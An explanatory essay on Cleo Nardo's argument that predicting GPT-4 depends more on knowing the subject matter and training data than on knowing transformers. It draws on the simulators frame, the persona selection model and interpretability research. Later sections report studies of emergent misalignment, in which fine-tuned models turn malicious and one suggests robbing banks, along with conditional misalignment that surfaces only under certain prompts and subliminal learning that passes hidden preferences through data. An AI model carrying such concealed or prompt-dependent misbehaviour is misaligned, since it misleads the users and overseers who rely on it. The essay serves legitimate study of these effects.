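# Cleo Nardo's argument that predicting GPT-4 takes knowledge of the world, not of transformers

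## What the post claims and what it concedes

In March 2023 Cleo Nardo published a short, informal post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. It was about GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released that week. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Nardo argued that someone who wants to predict what such a program will write should study the subject of the text rather than how the program works.

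The post opens with a scene from *Julius Caesar*. On 15 March 44 BC, Caesar's wife begs him not to go to the Senate because she has had a bad dream. He agrees, but Decius Brutus changes his mind, and in Shakespeare's version Caesar calls for his robe and goes to the meeting where the conspirators kill him. Nardo rewrote the last line so that Caesar stays at home, and asked how GPT-4 would continue. It might write a history in which the Roman Republic lasts for two thousand years, or Caesar might still die by some other means. "I don't know," Nardo wrote. The post never reports the model's answer, so the scene illustrates the argument without testing it.

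The example is still a good illustration. A reader who remembers the play knows that the conspirators worried Caesar might stay at home and agreed to go to his house and fetch him. A continuation in which Brutus and the others turn up at the door is therefore a reasonable guess, and reading about neural networks would not suggest it.

### How a model like GPT-4 comes about

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt (the text a user supplies) can therefore lead to different continuations, and predicting the output has to mean predicting what sort of text is likely.

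The probabilities come mainly from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers run a huge body of text through the network and adjust its internal numbers to lower a score called the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

This score is the average, over N tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. On average, the score is lowest when the model's probabilities match the training distribution, the statistical pattern of the text it learned from, including which texts are common and which are rare.

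A model that has only been pretrained continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses chosen examples, human ratings or task rewards. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes pretraining on public and licensed text, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also describes GPT-4 as a transformer, the neural network design that most later language models also use. In these models, the computation at each token can draw on the tokens before it. OpenAI withheld nearly everything else, including the model's size and the make-up of its dataset. An outsider in March 2023 could study transformers in general but could not inspect GPT-4's own design or its training text.

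Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside the network that produce it. Nardo holds that the blog posts of Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher in that field, would not help a reader with the Caesar scene.

### The claim and the advice

Nardo's claim covers predicting, explaining and controlling the model's output. Predicting means stating the output in advance, and explaining means accounting for it after seeing it. Controlling, in the post's sense, means writing a prompt to produce a particular type of continuation, and does not include further training of the model. For the Caesar scene, Nardo's advice for all three goals is to study Shakespearean drama, Early Modern English and the politics of the late Republic. Nardo says that learning about transformers "is not helpful for predicting, explaining, or controlling the output of the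 model".

Nardo reasons that a network's output depends on its architecture and training algorithm, and on its training dataset, and offers the "rough rule-of-thumb" that knowing the dataset is far more useful for predicting the output. On this view, predicting GPT-4's output on Esperanto or on code in the programming language Haskell requires knowing the language in question. Nardo compares this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whose chess moves are supposedly easier to predict from knowledge of chess tactics than of its search algorithm. The post also relies on the expectation that, as loss falls, a model's probabilities approach those of the source of its training text.

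Nardo also uses the example of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which allows a rough estimate of how often the rule works. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 answered 86.4 percent of the questions correctly. Someone who knew all the answers and predicted that GPT-4 would give them would have been right about six times in seven, without knowing what a transformer is. But they would have had no way to tell which questions GPT-4 would get wrong.

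Few people can read a dataset of that size, and nobody outside OpenAI had access to this one, so Nardo uses the world as a stand-in. Nardo reasons that GPT-4 was trained on approximately everything, so knowing its dataset amounts to knowing the facts about every aspect of the world, or, more practically, asking someone who knows the relevant ones. This substitution is imprecise because a text corpus records what people write, and people write about some things far more than others. In an example from OpenAI, a test question asks for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer, the son of an actor, whose first name is Elvis. The right answer is Perkins, but GPT-4 chose Presley. A music historian who went by the facts would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would choose Perkins, while someone who considered how often each name follows "Elvis" would have had a better chance of predicting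 its answer.

Nardo advises consulting a domain expert, such as asking an organic chemist what GPT-4 is likely to answer to an organic chemistry question, why it got an answer wrong, and which prompt would get a better one. The post half-jokingly defines a Shakespeare professor as someone who has closely studied one small batch of GPT-4's training data and knows many of the regularities the model might have learned from it. Nardo expected this situation to last for only a few generations of models.

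### Tone and context in prompts

Nardo thinks most people already have enough background knowledge to write good prompts, and so does not want AI companies to hire poetry graduates. Programmers have this knowledge too but have trained themselves not to use it. The tone of a comment and the connotations of a variable's name do not affect how a compiler translates code for the machine, so people who work with compilers learn to ignore them. Nardo calls the opposite habit "vibe-awareness", which means paying attention to how a request is phrased, what its words suggest beyond their literal meaning, and what a reader would infer from it. A related habit, "context-relevance", is remembering that surrounding words and unstated assumptions shape the reply.

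The post's quiz includes a question about whether a chatbot is more likely to lie to a user who writes politely and formally than to one who writes casually. Later experiments tested a related question, whether tone changes accuracy. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave three models very polite, neutral and very rude versions of exam questions. Rudeness lowered the accuracy of two models on some humanities subjects, but the effect mostly disappeared when the researchers pooled the subjects. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) tried seven tones on 570 MMLU questions and found larger but inconsistent effects. Threats reduced ChatGPT-5-nano's accuracy from 82.4 to 71.2 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with threats (90.7 percent) than with a neutral prompt (89.4). Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did worst with flattery, scoring 60.5 percent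 compared with 70.9 for neutral wording.

These experiments score single-letter answers, and tone can matter more in free text, where most of Nardo's advice applies. Still, tone did affect some of the models, as vibe-awareness would suggest. Social intuition was not enough to predict the direction of the effect, because it gives only one guess about how a listener reacts to a threat, and that guess can't be right for two models that move in opposite directions.

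### The informal proof

Nardo gives what the post calls an informal proof that every specialist has something to contribute. Nardo assumes that GPT-4 knows everything that any person knows about the world. If only one person had discovered a particular fact, that person would then be the only one who knows that GPT-4 knows it.

The premise is false, and it fails in the case the proof is about, a fact known to only one person. GPT-4 learned from text, and such a fact has almost never been written down, so it would almost never be in the training data. GPT-4 also missed much that newspaper readers knew, because the vast majority of its pretraining data, according to OpenAI, ended in September 2021, eighteen months before the release.

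A model asked for a fact it never saw may well invent one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Knowing his own birthday gave Kalai no clue to which date the model would produce.

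The paper also derives why a pretrained model should make such errors even if its training text contains none. The derivation compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can act as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 · (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

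where |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to erroneous ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold. For birthdays both corrections are small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and because pretraining tends to produce good calibration. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no sorter can do well on those missing from the text, and the writer inherits the failure. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Nothing in this argument depends on transformers. It sinks the informal proof but rather helps the rule of thumb behind it, since the quantity that forecasts the errors is a property of the dataset.

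A model can get some facts right even if they don't appear in its training text. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, use an older distinction between arbitrary facts, such as the year *The Shining* came out, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. The inequality 2.345754 < 8.754 is systematic, so a model can get it right without having seen it. Models can also infer some facts from scattered hints. The experiments in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 further on thousands of statements giving the distance between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement identified the city, but the model could afterwards answer that it was Paris and say what people eat there. This kind of inference was unreliable on harder tasks.

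Private knowledge of an unpublished scientific result falls somewhere in between. Uzunoglu and colleagues describe a frontier of statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If the frontier statements that a model produces are true with average probability γ, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods among them is γ/(1 − γ), which is one to one at γ = 1/2 and one to nine at γ = 1/10. A chemist with an unpublished result therefore cannot conclude that GPT-4 has learned it. At best, the result is one of several statements that the model might produce, some of them false.

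Even if the premise is limited to facts that the training text contains, the proof has a second problem, because a model may hold a fact and still fail to state it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse (from "where did Oasis play their first gig?" to "which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they could not recall about a quarter to a third of them. The failures were concentrated among obscure facts and reversed questions.

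Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found a starker version in three smaller open models. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and trained a simple classifier to judge from the model's internal computations which answers were correct. For 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every false one, even though the model never gave the true answer in its 1,000 attempts. An expert who expected the model to give these answers because they were true and well documented would have been wrong each time. The evidence that the model held these facts came from examining its internal computations.

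### The disclaimer

Nardo ends the post by taking back its strongest sentence. "Learning about transformers is definitely useful," Nardo writes, and for behaviour across all prompts "the best thing to learn is the transformer architecture", because it helps show which regularities such models can and cannot learn. Nardo's remaining claim covers only behaviour on a particular prompt, for which it is "normally" best to learn something about the external world.

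The two statements are not quite consistent. Behaviour across all prompts is made up of behaviour on single prompts. If the architecture rules out learning some regularity, anyone who knows this can predict a failure on each prompt that depends on it. So "not helpful" cannot be literally true, even for single prompts. Most prompts do not involve such limits, though, and for those, knowing the subject matter still helps more than knowing the architecture. The word "normally" allows for the exceptions.

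Nardo also conceded in the comments that researchers need not learn more facts about the world to understand GPT-4. Nardo said they should use the facts they already have, which programming habits lead them to suppress, and ask an expert when those facts are not enough. When a reader pointed out that the post told people to learn about Shakespearean drama, Nardo agreed to add the words "on this particular prompt".

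Given these concessions, and the distinction between the world and text about it, the most defensible claim is narrower than the post's original one. If a particular prompt is on a subject that people have written about at length, knowing the subject and how people write about it is usually more helpful for predicting the gist of GPT-4's output than general knowledge of transformers.

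## The link to the simulators view of language models

Nardo's advice draws on an older idea of what a language model is, from *Simulators*, an essay published in September 2022 by a writer who uses the name janus. Writers on AI risk had sorted possible AI systems into types: agents that pursue goals, oracles that answer questions truthfully, genies that carry out commands, and tools built for one task. janus argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, fitted none of them. It could write lines for a character with a goal and, just as well, for that character's enemy. It could answer questions, but pretraining had rewarded realistic text, not true text, and a realistic answer is often wrong.

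janus compared the model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and a student who fails it, and nobody looks at the failed paper and decides that physics has not mastered the course. A trained model is likewise a rule, and applying it over and over plays out some process, such as a conversation or a news story. janus called the rule a simulator and the things it plays out simulacra. On this view, goals, knowledge and mistakes belong to the simulacra, so "does GPT-3 know this fact?" has no single answer. One prompt may produce a character who knows it and another prompt a character who doesn't.

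For janus, a simulator is any model trained to predict data, whatever its architecture, and the data can be text, pixels or game states. A recurrent neural network (an older design than the transformer) counts, and so does a table of how often each word follows the words before it. Nardo's claim requires a definition that doesn't depend on architecture. If the output depends mainly on which process the model is simulating, someone who wants to predict the output should study that process rather than the transformer.

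### The weighted average

A prompt rarely settles which process it came from. A page of blank verse about Caesar might belong to Shakespeare's play, a parody or a school exercise. Nardo dealt with this uncertainty in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, a set of notes that turns janus's picture into a formula. Nardo supposes that there is a set of possible text-generating processes, and that the model's prediction is an average of what each of them would write next:

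p(next token | prompt) = Σ w(s) · p(next token | prompt, s)

w(s) = p(s) · p(prompt | s) / p(prompt)

The sum runs over every process s. Bayes' rule gives the weight w(s), which starts from how common the process is, p(s), and goes up or down according to how well the process accounts for the prompt. Nardo calls each process a premise, meaning a whole imagined world that produces text. A simulacrum is a thing inside that world, like Caesar or Decius in the play.

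The Caesar scene shows how the formula works, although every number in what follows is invented. Suppose there are only two premises, a tragedy in Shakespeare's manner and an alternative history. Before Caesar's last line, the tragedy has weight 0.96 and the alternative history 0.04, which is odds of 24 to 1. The altered line, in which Caesar stays at home, is six times as likely in an alternative history as in a tragedy. The odds drop to 4 to 1, so the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. If Caesar dies in 90 percent of the tragedies and 30 percent of the alternative histories, then

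p(Caesar dies) = 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78

The weights keep changing as the model writes. If Caesar dies in the continuation, the weight of the tragedy rises to 0.72/0.78, or about 0.92. If he lives, it falls to 0.08/0.22, or about 0.36. The average of the two, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is still 0.8. Nardo notes that in general, for a model with unlimited context, the expected change in the weights is zero.

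A scholar of Elizabethan drama could supply the 0.9, and a reader of alternative histories could supply the 0.3. Neither would know the weight of 0.8, which depends on how common each kind of text is and how often each contains such a line. With even weights, the chance that Caesar dies would fall from 0.78 to 0.6. So the formula supports Nardo's advice to ask experts, but only if someone can also say how much each expert's opinion should count, which depends on the training distribution.

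Real models also have a limited context window, the stretch of text they can take into account at once. Nardo gives the example of the prompt "311101011". While the 3 is in the window, a string of pure ones and zeros is an unlikely premise. Once the 3 drops out, that premise gains weight. Readers doubted that this mattered much for GPT-4, whose larger version had a window of 32,768 tokens, and pointed out that a chat product can keep the start of a conversation and drop something else. Still, someone who knows the length of the window can predict this change in the output, which knowledge of the text's subject would not reveal.

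### Many ways to split the average

The formula has a difficulty that Nardo calls the preferred decomposition problem. The model supplies only the total, 0.78 in the Caesar example, which can be split in many ways. It could come from a single premise in which Caesar dies 78 percent of the time, or from two premises, one with weight 0.78 in which he always dies and one with weight 0.22 in which he never does. Nardo's own example is a prompt saying that Alice tossed a coin 100 times. The natural explanation of the model's predictions is a mixture of a fair coin and two biased ones, but one odd coin that is fair about 90 percent of the time would explain them equally well, as would 2^100 processes that each print one fixed sequence. Nardo concedes that without some reason to prefer one split, the theory is "either ill-defined, trivial, or arbitrary".

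One solution is to choose the split that people find most useful. Nardo asks the reader to picture three experts in a room, one on fair coins and one on each kind of biased coin. Splitting the prediction into those three coins is useful because one can send the prompt to each expert and average their answers. Nobody is an expert on a process that prints one particular string of heads and tails, so a split into such processes is less useful. In the same way, a dialogue between Caesar and Cicero about their mothers contains a Caesar simulacrum if and only if historians of the late Republic are the people who can best predict, explain and control the model's output.

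Nardo calls this the pragmatic solution. It makes the theory "merely a recommendation about who to consult about GPT-4", the same recommendation as in Nardo's better-known post, *Want to predict/explain/control the output of GPT-4*. Nardo accepts the recommendation but denies that it is all the theory means. Nardo expects the right split to come from some objective structure in the trained model, much as physicists try to recover tables and tigers from the equations of quantum mechanics. The notes do not say what that structure is.

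They do give a test for when a simulacrum is real, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Under this test, a pattern is real if theories that include it explain and predict well. This brings Nardo back quite close to the pragmatic solution, since usefulness is the criterion in both. The main difference is that Dennett's test does not depend on whether a human expert on the pattern exists. This difference does not matter for the narrower purpose of deciding whom to ask about a prompt. Whether the advice works depends on whether the experts predict well, and one can check that without settling which split is the true one.

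### What falling loss guarantees

Why should a trained network behave like such an average at all? A network with random weights does not. Nardo's answer in both posts is that training pushes the model towards the source of its data, and there is a standard piece of mathematics behind this. One can write the average cross-entropy loss over the training distribution as

loss = H + D

where H is the entropy of the text, the part that no predictor can remove, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. D is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. So as the loss falls towards H, knowing the regularities in the data becomes enough to predict the model.

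Nardo defines an ideal model called LLM-∞ as the limiting case. It builds on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that combines the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data, giving shorter programs more weight. LLM-∞ applies this method to the whole training corpus, cut into passages the length of a context window and shuffled so that their order carries no information. No computer could run it. It has no layers or attention mechanism, and its only limits are the amount of text and the length of the window. Nardo admits to using it as a "first-order approximation" when predicting real models.

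The weak point is that D is an average over training text, so strange predictions on a prompt that almost never occurs there barely change D. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in the comments under Nardo's post. For example, a model could estimate, for each context, the probability that the text comes from its training data. If the estimate is below 1 in 100,000, the model puts 99 percent of its probability on the rare token "Xf". Otherwise it predicts normally.

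The cost of this habit is easy to bound under three assumptions. The first is that the estimates are well calibrated on a mixture of half training text and half other text, so that of all the contexts the model flags, fewer than 1 in 100,000 really are training text. Since the two halves are equal in size, the model then flags at most about 1 in 100,000 training contexts. The second is that on flagged contexts the other tokens share the remaining 1 percent in their usual proportions. Each becomes a hundred times less likely, which adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the loss on that token. The third is that "Xf" is never the right answer, which is the worst case. Then

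extra loss ≤ 0.00001 · 4.6 = 0.000046 per token

A single token to which the model gives a probability of one half adds a loss about 15,000 times the bound. The bound assumes an equal mixture. If training text were only a thousandth of the mixture, the bound would be 999 times higher, about 0.046, though the model could offset this with a stricter threshold.

Nobody has reported a model with this habit, and pretraining does nothing to encourage it. Greenblatt himself thought in 2023 that the point mattered little, though he expected it could matter more as models got better at detecting when they were outside their training data. The example does show that low loss alone does not make a model faithful on unusual prompts, such as the altered Caesar scene. If GPT-4 continues that scene sensibly, it does so because of how transformers trained in the usual way generalise. Greenblatt concluded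 in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* that where the training objective leaves behaviour open, one has to reason about the architecture and the training algorithm. This is awkward for Nardo's argument, which was meant to show that neither is important for predicting GPT-4's response to a single prompt.

### Criticism of the frame

Greenblatt's essay also criticizes the word "simulator". His example is a news story that opens with the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. He estimated that an OpenAI model was about 90 percent sure the text came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, but it could hardly have known which of the paper's writers was responsible, so its next-token prediction reflects all the candidates. Greenblatt thinks "simulation" suggests a single world running forward, and he prefers to say that the model predicts. Nardo's weighted average already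 allows for multiple candidates, and a defender of the simulators view replied that it had always meant a simulation of many worlds, which narrows as the prompt grows. Greenblatt agreed that this was the correct reading of janus, but objected that people don't normally use "simulation" that way.

Greenblatt's other criticism, that a model can predict well and still generate badly, has more substance. A good model could be altered to give a 1 percent chance at every step to a made-up token that never occurs in its training data, and to do anything at all once that token has appeared. This would add only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, to the loss per token. Yet the chance that an output of 1,000 tokens contains the made-up token would be 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996 percent. Small errors can build up in use because the model continues from its own text, whereas in training it always continues from real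 text. Greenblatt granted that a model with perfect loss would escape the problem, but no real model has one. He suspected, but wasn't sure, that the repetitive loops models sometimes fall into are a natural example.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further and called the essay's core thesis wrong. He defined a simulator as something that works out a system's future by stepping it forward in time, and he doubted that GPT-4 predicts text that way. His example is a web page that gives a cryptographic hash followed by the text that produced it. A hash is easy to compute from the text but practically impossible to reverse. The person who made the page had the text first and then swapped the order, so imitating that person step by step does not help a model that sees the hash first. More generally, Habryka expected the model to do a lot of plain problem-solving that resembles nothing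 in the writer's mind.

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, answered that janus had made no claim about the inside of the model. In Steiner's account, the text moves forward in time, one token per step, and the network supplies the rule. Habryka objected that under such a loose definition even AlphaZero simulates chess games, and asked what the word would then help anyone predict. Steiner replied that nobody can give AlphaZero the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and have it go on playing like Carlsen. AlphaZero looks for winning moves, while a text predictor continues in the manner of whoever seems to be writing. This difference in behaviour is real, and it also weakens Nardo's comparison of GPT-4 with AlphaZero, which learned from games against itself and so has no human dataset that someone could study to predict it.

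Another defender suggested working out what real process most likely produced the text so far, then predicting what that process would write next. This is close to Nardo's advice. Habryka pointed out that language models know more than any living person, so no real process writes quite like them. The defender then limited the method to models that have only been through pretraining, and added that such models do have trouble combining things that no one person usually combines, such as rap lyrics and careful reasoning about the benefits of donating blood. GPT-4, the model Nardo was writing about, falls outside that limit because it has been through post-training.

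Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, complained that the frame explains nothing, since anything GPT-4 says can be put down to its simulating someone who would say it. He also cited the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", which he would not expect if intelligent characters inside the model controlled its output. Others replied that *Simulators* doesn't posit such characters, and that people, too, find a foreign word easier to recall in one direction than in the other. The reversal argument seems to be against a claim that *Simulators* doesn't make. The complaint about empty explanations is better, because for any output one can invent a character who would have written it. It no longer holds when someone commits to the premises and weights beforehand, since a predicted probability of 0.78 that Caesar dies is wrong if he dies in only 30 of 100 continuations.

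Nardo defends the word on more philosophical grounds. In *The algorithm isn’t doing X, it’s just doing Y*, Nardo argues that if a machine that does one task can be made to do another with little extra work, and vice versa, then it makes no sense to ask which one it is "really" doing. In a comment there, Nardo separates this from the technical question of whether a given model has the structure of the weighted average, and allows that the answer might be different for GPT-2 and GPT-4. A reader brought up video game software, which reproduces the usual look of light with shortcuts that have little to do with how light travels. Calling it a light simulator is harmless unless the scene is full of mirrors and coloured glass. By analogy, asking what the likely author would write should work for ordinary prompts but mislead on hashes.

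### Assistants as selected characters

janus wrote about models fresh from pretraining, and most people now use assistants. The fullest attempt to carry the frame over comes from three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, who credit janus among others and claim no originality for the basic idea. They keep the separation between the model and the characters it plays out. In pretraining, on their account, a model learns to simulate a huge cast of people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant, and a user who talks to Claude or ChatGPT is mostly dealing with that character.

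They also keep something like weight updates in their account. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request, and they expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. This explains why models trained to slip security flaws into code began to talk about harming humans, a result that surprised many researchers. Someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious in other ways. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, the same answers showed only obedience, and the models did not become malicious more broadly.

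Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of this view is too strong. That version holds that an assistant is still a pure predictor and that post-training has merely changed the weights. In an experiment that supports their objection, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who would flip a coin and ask a harmless question about dice if it landed heads, or request a script for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, leaving the model to complete the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants, the pretrained model underneath typically gave each side a probability of about half. Nardo's expert on fair coins would have predicted the pretrained model well and the assistant badly. Predicting the assistant required knowing what the Assistant likes, even though the sentence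 being completed was the user's.

The experiment does not show whether the preference is a trait of the Assistant that carries over into other voices or whether the network as a whole has acquired preferences of its own. The paper describes a range of views between these two and does not choose among them. As evidence against the network having its own agenda, it reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, continued the text as if it were part of a programming file, much as a pretrained model would.

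In a shorter summary, *Persona selection model*, Anthropic raises the worry that longer and more intensive post-training will make its systems less like characters. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not find that their account became a worse guide that year. They think the account could fail if developers train models for work with no human precedent, such as reading industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once.

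## What interpretability researchers object

Interpretability researchers agreed with much of Nardo's post. Ryan Greenblatt, who had done interpretability research, commented that he had found it important to read the text his small models were trained on. He had read an extremely large amount of OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data, and thought that researchers who skip this step make silly errors. For instance, they might notice that only the larger versions of GPT-2 can complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" and wrongly conclude that smaller models don't know facts. Knowing where the Eiffel Tower is rarely helps a model predict web text. Knowing which team Tom Brady plays for helps far more, because people write about sport so often.

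Another commenter thought that reading a few hundred thousand tokens of training text would probably teach more than learning how transformers work. A third doubted this, estimating that in the 100 hours needed to understand transformers, a person could read about a million tokens, or 0.0002 percent of GPT-3's training text. Which patterns a sample reveals depends more on its size than on its share of the whole text. If a million tokens make up 1,000 documents, a habit found in 1 percent of documents will turn up about ten times. A habit found in one document per 100,000 has a 1 percent chance of turning up.

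But such reading also reveals effects of how text is processed, which knowledge of the world doesn't cover. The second commenter pointed out that models struggle with rhymes and puns because they receive text as tokens, which hide how words are spelled and pronounced. Models also sometimes repeat whole paragraphs, which the commenter blamed on errors in converting web pages to plain text. A scholar of comic verse would know about neither tokens nor conversion errors. These examples support Nardo's preference for the dataset over the architecture, but they weaken the further step of treating the world as a stand-in for the dataset.

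### Which training data?

Greenblatt's main objection was that OpenAI had also post-trained GPT-4. He guessed that the post-training data, if it were public, would often be considerably more useful to read than the pretraining text. He didn't think this contradicted the spirit of the post, since people would still be studying data. He also thought that anyone who wants a model to behave a certain way can often just train it to, although outside users of GPT-4 couldn't do this in March 2023.

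Later experiments support a stronger objection than Greenblatt's, because in some cases reading the post-training data would not have been enough to predict the model's behavior. One is the insecure-code result that Marks and colleagues explain by the Assistant's character. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws, and it became malicious on unrelated subjects too. Secure code did not have this effect, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes. When *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and 13.4 points on a more general test.

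Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user needed cash quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. A mechanic who read the training data would have expected bad advice about cars, but predicting the criminal suggestions requires asking what kind of character gives bad car advice.

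Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, also looked for the cause inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into a small number of active features drawn from a large stock, in this case 2.1 million. Their search went as follows:

1. They measured how active each feature was before and after the harmful training.
2. They picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen.
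3. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o and checked whether its answers became malicious.
4. They weakened the most effective ones in the retrained models to see whether the malicious answers went away.

This left ten features. Strengthening the most influential one was enough to make the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained models. Wang and colleagues looked at the documents that activated this feature most, found mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and named it the "toxic persona" feature. So they needed access to the network to find the feature, but they interpreted it through the sort of reading that Nardo recommends.

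The feature also gave an early warning, becoming clearly more active when only 5 percent of the training examples contained insecure code and the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Mild misalignment appeared only at 75 percent. Someone who inspected the dataset could have found the bad code, but would not have known how much of it was enough to cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy, since they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had questions that brought it out. It is less clear that the method would find a problem nobody had noticed.

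The same data also affects different models differently. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that few models became misaligned after training on insecure code. The models came from four families and had between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It cites another team's finding of no misaligned answers from Qwen3-32B. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), however, reports lower alignment scores in all four models it tested, including two larger Qwen models. These results may be compatible, because a score can fall without any answer becoming bad enough to count as misaligned. The models differ in pretraining text as well as architecture, so the variation doesn't show that architecture is responsible. But no one could have predicted what a given model would do from the insecure code alone.

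Even testing the finished model can mislead. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of insecure code and examples of helpful, harmless answers. They looked aligned on the standard questions but became misaligned when the same questions came with a system prompt (an opening instruction from the developer) about coding. The effect was stronger when the mixture contained more insecure code. Knowledge of the post-training data helps here because it suggests which prompts to try.

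### Numbers that carry a preference

Subliminal learning is harder to reconcile with Nardo's advice, because nobody could have predicted the effect by reading the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues described it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) as follows. They instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a "student" model, which never sees the instruction, on 10,000 of the rest. In some cases, the student then names the cat as its favourite animal far more often than it did before training.

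Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for cats passed from teacher to student mainly when both models had the same starting point, as two copies of one model do. A mathematician studying the number lists would have found nothing about cats in them. The signal is in the data in some sense. According to Nief and colleagues, other researchers traced it to the digits where teacher and student would have made different predictions, and the effect disappeared when they left those digits out of training. But finding those digits requires running both models.

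Nief and colleagues then showed that the outcome depends heavily on a technical setting. Their students learned through LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

W₀ is a table of the model's original weights, and α controls the size of the correction. B is a tall, narrow table, A is a short, wide one, and the rank r is both the width of B and the height of A. A low rank means training can change the model in only a few independent ways. For a square table with 4,096 rows, rank 8 means adjusting 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

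For students of a wolf-loving teacher, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf varied with the rank. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned wolves 8.9 percent of the time before this training.

| Rank | Answers that mention a wolf |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

The teacher's instruction and the method of generating the numbers were the same throughout, so knowledge of the dataset cannot explain the differences. This is a direct but narrow counterexample to Nardo's rule of thumb that the dataset is far more useful to know about than the architecture and training algorithm. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the wording around the question. The rank-32 student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers under the system prompt it had seen in training, and in 12.9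 percent without a system prompt. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but they trained those models through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not disclose the details of its method, so the conditions for subliminal learning in those models are unclear.

### Beyond one right answer

Another objection in the thread was about what counts as an explanation. One commenter suggested that the best explanation of why ChatGPT gives "Paris" as the capital of France is that Paris is the capital of France. A second commenter found this unsatisfying because it leaves many related questions open, such as which capitals the model gets wrong and why, whether it knows which cities are near each other, and how it handles countries that have changed their capital. This commenter brought up Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Its correct answers were less interesting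 than how it got them, which was by reacting to the body language of the people around it.

Some of these questions don't require looking inside the model. To find out which capitals it gets wrong, one can ask it for all of them. How people write may then be a good guide to the reasons, while knowing the correct capital or the design of the transformer doesn't help much. Sydney appears in far more text than Canberra, so a model that gets Australia's capital wrong will probably answer Sydney.

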